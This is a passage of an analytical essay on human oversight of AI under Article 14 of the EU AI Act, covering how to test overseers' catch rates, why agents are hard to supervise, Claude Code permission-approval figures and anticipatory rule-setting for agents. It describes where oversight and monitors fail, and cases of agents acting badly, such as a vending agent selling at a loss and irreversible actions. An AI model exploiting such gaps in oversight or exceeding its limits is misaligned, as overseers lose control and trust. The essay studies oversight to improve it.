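Green's demand for evidence has had more effect on research than on the law, since the AI Act doesn't specify what share of errors human overseers must catch. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which are expensive and would have to cover many different settings.

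The size of the test depends partly on how precise the answer has to be. If a bank plants 20 bad scores and its officers catch 12, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 100 planted scores, the margin would shrink to about ten percentage points either way. A large bank can run a test that size, but a clinic with three doctors probably can't, so it would make sense for the provider to pool results from many customers.

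### What oversight offers besides accuracy

Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight to fairness as non-discrimination, and also to accountability and empathy. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person to listen, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* treats the right to object as a way to restore a person's dignity, and adds that a different judge should re-examine the case.

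This is a good argument for some forms of oversight. The freelance translator benefits from a conversation in which she can explain her uneven income, even if the bank still refuses her. Hers is also the kind of case where people can add most. HIIG, a German research institute, found in a study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. And decisions that nobody can contest would lack legitimacy even if they were usually right.

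But none of this justifies a reviewer who never meets the applicant and clicks "confirm" after 20 seconds. That reviewer offers no empathy and no real chance to contest the decision. If dignity is the aim, the bank should spend less on having people approve every file and more on appeals. It should also measure whether applicants know they can appeal and whether those who do get a fresh decision.

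Defenders also argue that bad design causes many of the failures. The EDPS warned that adding a human doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes. Few of the overseers who failed in the literature had enough time, useful information and feedback. Sterz and colleagues describe a better arrangement, where a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system applies it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the proposed set.

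The design argument seems right, since effort and cues clearly change how people perform, but it would be more convincing if researchers had shown that good design works over months in ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial verification tasks. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is an exception. It is a three-month study of tutors who oversaw an AI system and then used a modified interface. It treats oversight as a job that has to meet people's psychological needs, and warns that overseers of a highly accurate system may feel useless.

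### How Article 14 fits AI agents

AI agents are harder to oversee because they choose their own steps and take many of them, often quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A person approving the discounts one at a time might have found each of them reasonable.

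Some critics argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the people responsible, and that its oversight provisions suit AI agents badly. Many agents also fall outside those provisions, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include agents that screen job applicants, but usually not agents that write code.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the Act's wording. The Act doesn't define "agent", but they think its existing requirements cover agents in principle. They also think standards for Article 14 must deal with the gap that autonomous, multi-step work creates. They still conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. By April 2026, when they wrote, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically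 on agents.

The abilities in Article 14 are hard to provide for an agent. Suppose a bank's agent moves a customer from one credit line to another. If an officer presses stop after the agent has closed the old line but before it has opened the new one, the customer has no credit. The provider would have to define a safe state for each stage of the task. The officer also can't reverse every action. They can reopen a credit line but can't unsend an email that told the customer's landlord about the closure.

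Human approval of important steps, which Singapore's framework for agents recommends, catches only some errors. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that a group of agents can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review. A reviewer who sees only the proposed step can also miss a breach that results from the sequence of steps, like the leaked deal documents in Janssen's example. Kaptein and colleagues would keep human approval, but use it selectively and show the reviewer what the agent did beforehand.

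### What people do when they oversee agents

Field data suggest that people stop scrutinising individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

A test using commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to Anthropic's figures, which the software vendor Hyrax repeats, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gave these figures to explain why it had made automatic approval the default for many customers, and it benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. But even if the testers'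 true rate were three times as high, they would have missed most of the dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so this rate doesn't measure errors caught. It does suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a permission request that comes after dozens of others.

Experience also changes how people supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, from February, of millions of interactions. jc-aiwiki reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The rate of interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved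 from being gates to being switches. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their taste. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Many organisations are more cautious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to be equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At a bank with 20,000 cases a month, the first system would require 1,920 more reviews a month, so a buyer who compared only accuracy could badly misjudge how many staff it would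 need.

Reviewing an agent's finished work is difficult too. In another experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident in the result, but they missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

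### Setting limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the human's work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but a monthly summary would not be detailed enough to show whether the agent had respected her commitments to colleagues and students.

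She writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask her. For example, the agent could be allowed to decline routine invitations, forbidden to discuss unpublished results, and required to pass on any message from a student in distress. The agent then works within those limits. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the agenda. She can intervene during the work, but mostly does so when one of her conditions is met.

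Managers already delegate to people in this way. But according to Baum and colleagues, an employee absorbs an organisation's unwritten values through training and conversation, while nobody can count on an agent to do so. The leader therefore has to write down much that she would never need to tell a human assistant. The method can fail at four points: she may leave out a rule, the system may translate a rule badly, the agent may not follow it, or she may miss the breach when she inspects the work later.

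Baum and colleagues say this arrangement is arguably compatible with Article 14. That seems plausible if the agenda comes with working alerts and a way to stop the agent. Written limits alone would probably not be enough, because an overseer must also be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and can't do so without knowing what the system is doing.

They also discuss two objections, one of them about moral luck. Under their account, the person who set the limits must answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Two leaders could write the same careful agenda, and only the one whose agent received an unusual email would have a disaster to answer for. This is easier to accept if answering for a disaster means explaining it and putting things right than if it means being punished.

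The other objection, that the leader would have only an illusion of control, is more worrying. Someone who has spent a day writing rules may feel in charge of an agent that misunderstands half of them. The proposal is philosophical, and the paper includes no test of how well people write such agendas or inspect the results. The leader could run a small test herself by sending her agent 50 invented emails, ten of which should trigger a rule, and counting how many of those ten reach her.
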